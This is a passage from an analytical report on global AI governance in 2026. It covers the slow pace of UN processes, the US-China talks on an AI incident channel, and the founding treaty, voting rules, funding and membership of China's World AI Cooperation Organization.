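The UN's work on AI has so far produced no binding law. The panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends in a summary, and the "common understandings" of 2027 will only feed into a review of the Compact. The Assembly will hold that review during the session that opens in September 2027, and may also decide then whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

China admits that the UN often fails to reach decisions or carry them out. The State Council office writes that agendas are left "discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented", and describes reform as a "gradual historical process". It blames countries that do not meet their obligations. Unmet obligations may explain why older agreements stall, but there is no global AI treaty for countries to breach. China's own principles make one harder to write. A treaty on dangerous AI would be of little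 use unless someone could check what laboratories were doing, and China's doctrine rules out outside supervision without the government's consent.

The UN is also slow. Governments agreed to create the Dialogue in September 2024 and held its first full session in July 2026, almost 22 months later. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times between the agreement and the session. Secretary-General António Guterres said when he opened the session that institutions cannot keep up with AI, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

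China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for consensus and a "gradual approach". China argues that states are more likely to follow rules they helped make, so a slow agreement may achieve more than a quick one that half the world ignores. This argument is persuasive for long-term work such as training engineers or aligning national standards. It is much weaker for a dangerous model that only two or three countries can build, because those countries could agree on precautions without waiting for the other 190.

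Resolution 79/325 limits both bodies to "the non-military domain", so they cannot take up some of the gravest uses of AI. Guterres still raised autonomous weapons in Geneva. China says that weapons should remain under human control at all times and that states should prevent an AI arms race. The white paper proposes no way to check whether any army, including China's, complies.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

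Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney wrote that the real question was whether "the world's two AI superpowers" could keep their rivalry from turning into a lasting technological rupture, a framing that left little role for the UN General Assembly.

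The clearest result on AI came in September, when Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to such incidents. Chip export controls stayed out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese government's version of the agreement refers to "AI" throughout, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

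*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the agreement leaves unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side must tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

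A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The chip dispute remained unresolved after the leaders met.

China presents these talks as compatible with its support for the UN. It called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported that Xi said at the White House that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The white paper also asks major countries to "lead by example". This language is closer to the "new type of major power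 relations" that China first offered Washington than to the idea of a world of equal states.

An incident channel between the United States and China would not disadvantage the other 191 UN members, and it may help them. Experts at the Brookings discussion in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems. But if these two countries, which build most of the leading models, agree on how to test them, other countries will probably end up with those methods without having had a say, which is China's complaint about the G7.

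## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers a seat in a new organisation to countries that such talks leave out. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". Xi took the idea to the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November, and officials were still preparing the launch in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

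Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Several sent only their ambassador in Beijing, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

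The organization went from proposal to treaty in only a year, partly because the drafters left many matters for later, including the chairperson's powers and most of the financial rules.

### Signing and ratifying

Chinese officials call all the signatories "founding members", but a signature only shows that a government intends to join. A state takes on a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in its legislature. The Agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

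Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first state to ratify. It also said that there were 38 founding members, without naming the newest, and that work to get WAICO running was under way. On 15 November, a commentary in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily presented China's ratification as an example for the other founders, which suggests that few, if any, had ratified by then. If none had, WAICO still needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

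### Purposes and limits

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the Agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

1. To develop and apply AI in a "human-centric" way that makes it available to all.
2. To expand cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development.
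3. To narrow the AI divide by making the technology and services easier to obtain.
4. To address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, support capacity-building, encourage joint scientific work and open-source software, and cooperate with other international bodies. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

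The matching platform is the least familiar of these. A health ministry in one member state could use it to request software that reads chest X-rays in rural clinics, for example, and a company or laboratory in another could offer a model, perhaps with training for the clinics' staff. This would be win-win cooperation in a literal sense, since the ministry would get a tool it needs and the supplier would gain a customer.

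Other provisions follow the doctrine closely. The Agreement lets any state apply and sets no conditions on its form of government or human rights record, which matches the doctrine's principle of mutual respect. The phrase "non-discriminatory environment" matches the principle of fairness and justice, and members can cite it against American export controls. However, the Council must approve new applicants, and only states can join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no realistic way to join because Beijing regards it as part of China.

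The Agreement is much weaker on safety. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, starts from China's 2025 proposal and argues for a WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor whether states comply. However, Article 3 of the Agreement does not include monitoring among the organisation's functions. Magliveras thinks the organisation might still produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, since a mandate to coordinate rules does not normally include a power to impose them. WAICO inspections of Chinese laboratories would also be hard to reconcile with China's view of sovereignty.

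### How the Council would vote

WAICO's two organs are the Council, where member states make decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and meets in plenary once a year.

Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must be present for a decision. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The numbers below assume that nobody abstains.

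| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that 13 votes would be enough in a Council of 29 and one vote in a Council of three. But 13 of 20 members present is 65%, just under two-thirds, and one of two is only half. His figures work if one of the members present abstains and the Council does not count abstainers as voting, as in the UN General Assembly. Even then, a decision by a single vote would be odd, because a member content to abstain would probably have let the proposal through at the consensus stage.

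His larger worry is sound, though. Only states that have ratified will sit in the Council, and the first sessions will probably adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions. In a Council of three, two governments could settle all of that for the dozens that come later. China has already ratified, so it will be one of the three, and it would need just one partner. (The other two could also outvote China, which is less likely if they are counting on its help.)

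In a full Council of 38, China would need the votes of 25 other members to win a contested decision and 12 others to block one. Nothing in the articles that Magliveras describes gives it a veto. WAICO's voting rules come closer to sovereign equality than those of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier. At the bank, votes depend largely on capital, and China holds over a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions.

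### Money, location and technology

China's influence in the organisation comes from hosting it. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, so the Secretariat will work alongside Chinese ministries and companies. WAICO had still not settled its leadership after the July signings, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

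Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union sorts its members into ten contribution classes, with an extra class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One attraction may be that it lets very poor states join for little money, though richer members must then cover most of the budget. China has by far the largest economy among the signatories.

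Besides contributions, WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, as long as the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn "lawful revenue" from cooperative projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help to fund an organisation whose platform brings it customers. The Council would have to decide whether such funding distorts WAICO's purposes, with little guidance from the Agreement.

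Technology is probably China's biggest source of influence. According to the UN panel's figures, China has more AI supercomputing power than all the other signatories combined. The other signatories can outvote China in the Council, but most of them will be on the demand side of the matching platform.

### An organisation outside the UN

In 2023 China wanted states to discuss an international institution for AI within the UN. But it then set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN, with whichever governments were willing to sign.

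China's answer is partly in the Agreement, which lists promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" among WAICO's functions. SESEC lists support for the UN, including help in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, as one of WAICO's three work priorities. The other part of the answer comes from Guterres, who attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

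In Xinhua's account, Guterres called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which links it to Chinese policy rather than to the UN's own work. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO has 38 signatories, while the UN's Global Dialogue had drawn delegations from 163 countries ten days earlier. Still, his trip to Shanghai for the ceremony suggests that he did not regard WAICO as a threat to the UN.

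The clause on convergence leaves open whether WAICO would adjust its work to what the UN agrees, or whether its members would settle a position in Shanghai and take it to the UN in Geneva and New York. Magliveras expects something like the second. He argues that UN bodies have produced no binding rules on AI, so if WAICO produced some, the Global Dialogue could hardly leave WAICO out of its deliberations. He describes the UN as "in tatters" and is not surprised that newcomers try to take over its role.

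How much WAICO overlaps with the Global Dialogue depends on the function. The Global Dialogue does not run projects, so a permanent WAICO staff that arranges training and matches hospitals with software would not compete with it. Coordinating members' rules and technical standards could, because thirty-eight governments that had already agreed on a standard would arrive at the UN as a bloc. WAICO differs from the "exclusive groups" that China criticises because any state may apply to join. But until most states join, it is not true multilateralism in China's own sense of decisions that all states take together.

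### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC names 37 of the signatories, of which 16 are in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include large developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) places the original 29 "in the Global South", which is roughly right but does not fit Russia, Belarus or Serbia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China's 1.4 billion people make up much of that population.

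In Southeast Asia, Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam signed even though all three dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea. Evidently, a dispute over what China calls its core interests does not necessarily keep a government out. The Philippines, which has had the most frequent confrontations with China at sea in recent years, is not on the list, and neither are Singapore and Thailand.

The list also includes no EU member and none of America's main allies in Asia. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing too, although one of them could be the unnamed thirty-eighth signatory. India's absence weakens the suggestion, reported by Magliveras, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. Seven BRICS members signed, but so did 30 countries outside the group.

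Governments seldom explain why they have not signed a treaty, so most of the reasons are guesswork. The American reason is the clearest, because the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. For the Europeans, Magliveras points to their existing rules, above all the EU's AI Act. That can't be the whole explanation, because nothing in WAICO's Agreement obviously prevents a member from keeping stricter laws at home. Serbia and Georgia, both candidates for EU membership, saw no obstacle. European governments may simply see little to gain from an organisation that mainly offers Chinese technology and training, and some political disadvantage in joining alongside Russia. India has objected since 2017 to Chinese political language in UN resolutions, and would have reason to avoid a body headquartered in Shanghai.

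### How much support from the Global South?

Two months before the signing, Basu doubted that China had won over developing countries. The signatures are a fair test of that doubt, and the results are mixed.

Fewer countries have signed up to WAICO than have backed Chinese initiatives that require less commitment. China's June white paper claimed nearly 160 countries and international organisations as backers of the Global Governance Initiative. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, according to Guangming Daily. WAICO, which will charge its members annual contributions, has 38 signatories. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference, so many delegations must have left without signing. Most of the Group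 of 77's more than 130 members have not signed either.

Still, 38 signatures in under four months is a good start for a new treaty. The signatories include Brazil and Indonesia, which are not China's clients and have other partners to choose from. The signatures show that some developing countries are willing to go beyond seminars, contrary to one reading of Basu.

But his main doubt concerned China's ideas, and the Agreement does not require signatories to share Beijing's view of sovereignty or censorship. A government can sign for the sake of training and cheap software. The lack of entry conditions made it easy for Brazil and Belarus to sign the same text, but it also makes their signatures poor evidence that they agree on anything beyond wanting better access to AI.

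### What WAICO might become

When Xi opened the conference on 17 July, alongside the announcement of WAICO, he pledged that China would provide 5,000 training places, regional centres, and AI weather-warning systems for 30 countries. Since WAICO did not yet legally exist, China would have to start delivering these itself. Divided equally among the other 37 signatories, the training places would come to about 135 each. That would be useful for a small country with few AI engineers but would make little difference to Indonesia. Guangming Daily mentions a progress report that China published in October but quotes no results from it.

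The pledges support a modest reading of WAICO as a new framework for aid that China was already giving. China had run workshops under its 2024 capacity-building plan before anyone signed the Agreement. Even if that is all WAICO turns out to be, a permanent organisation with annual meetings gives recipients a place to complain about broken promises, which they lack when they deal with Beijing individually.

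SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build "an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules". It describes the organization as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD's AI principles. In *WAICO emerges*, András Hárs (2026) calls the founding a landmark for AI regulation that also fits China's diplomatic ambitions very well, though he notes that most media overlooked it. The function of aligning rules and standards is the best evidence for this reading, but so far it is evidence only of intent, because there has been no Council to carry it out.

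The commercial interpretation of WAICO requires fewer things to happen. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's analysis that contrasts an open-source path "anchored in WAICO" with an American path of export controls and closed groups. Open models cost nothing to download, but a ministry that adopts one usually then needs computing power, support and staff who know the system. If Chinese firms supply those, their technical practices can become the local standard without any vote in the Council. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards", and compares the organisation to the Belt and Road. Washington has since made a second supplier more attractive. Its November chip rule names five countries as needing licences for the most advanced chips, and three of them (Brazil,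 Indonesia and Malaysia) had signed the Agreement in July.

Supporters see WAICO as a public good. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, Xinhua reported. *Global guests praise establishment of WAICO* (Wu, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, describes similar enthusiasm among foreign visitors, but guests at a conference tend to favor their host. A better argument is that help can be valuable even when the motive is commercial. A flood warning is as useful to a coastal village if a Chinese company profits from it. The main concern for the village's government is whether it can still afford to change suppliers ten years later. The Agreement's clauses on open source and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) would make switching easier if the Council enforced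 them against the member that supplies most of the technology.
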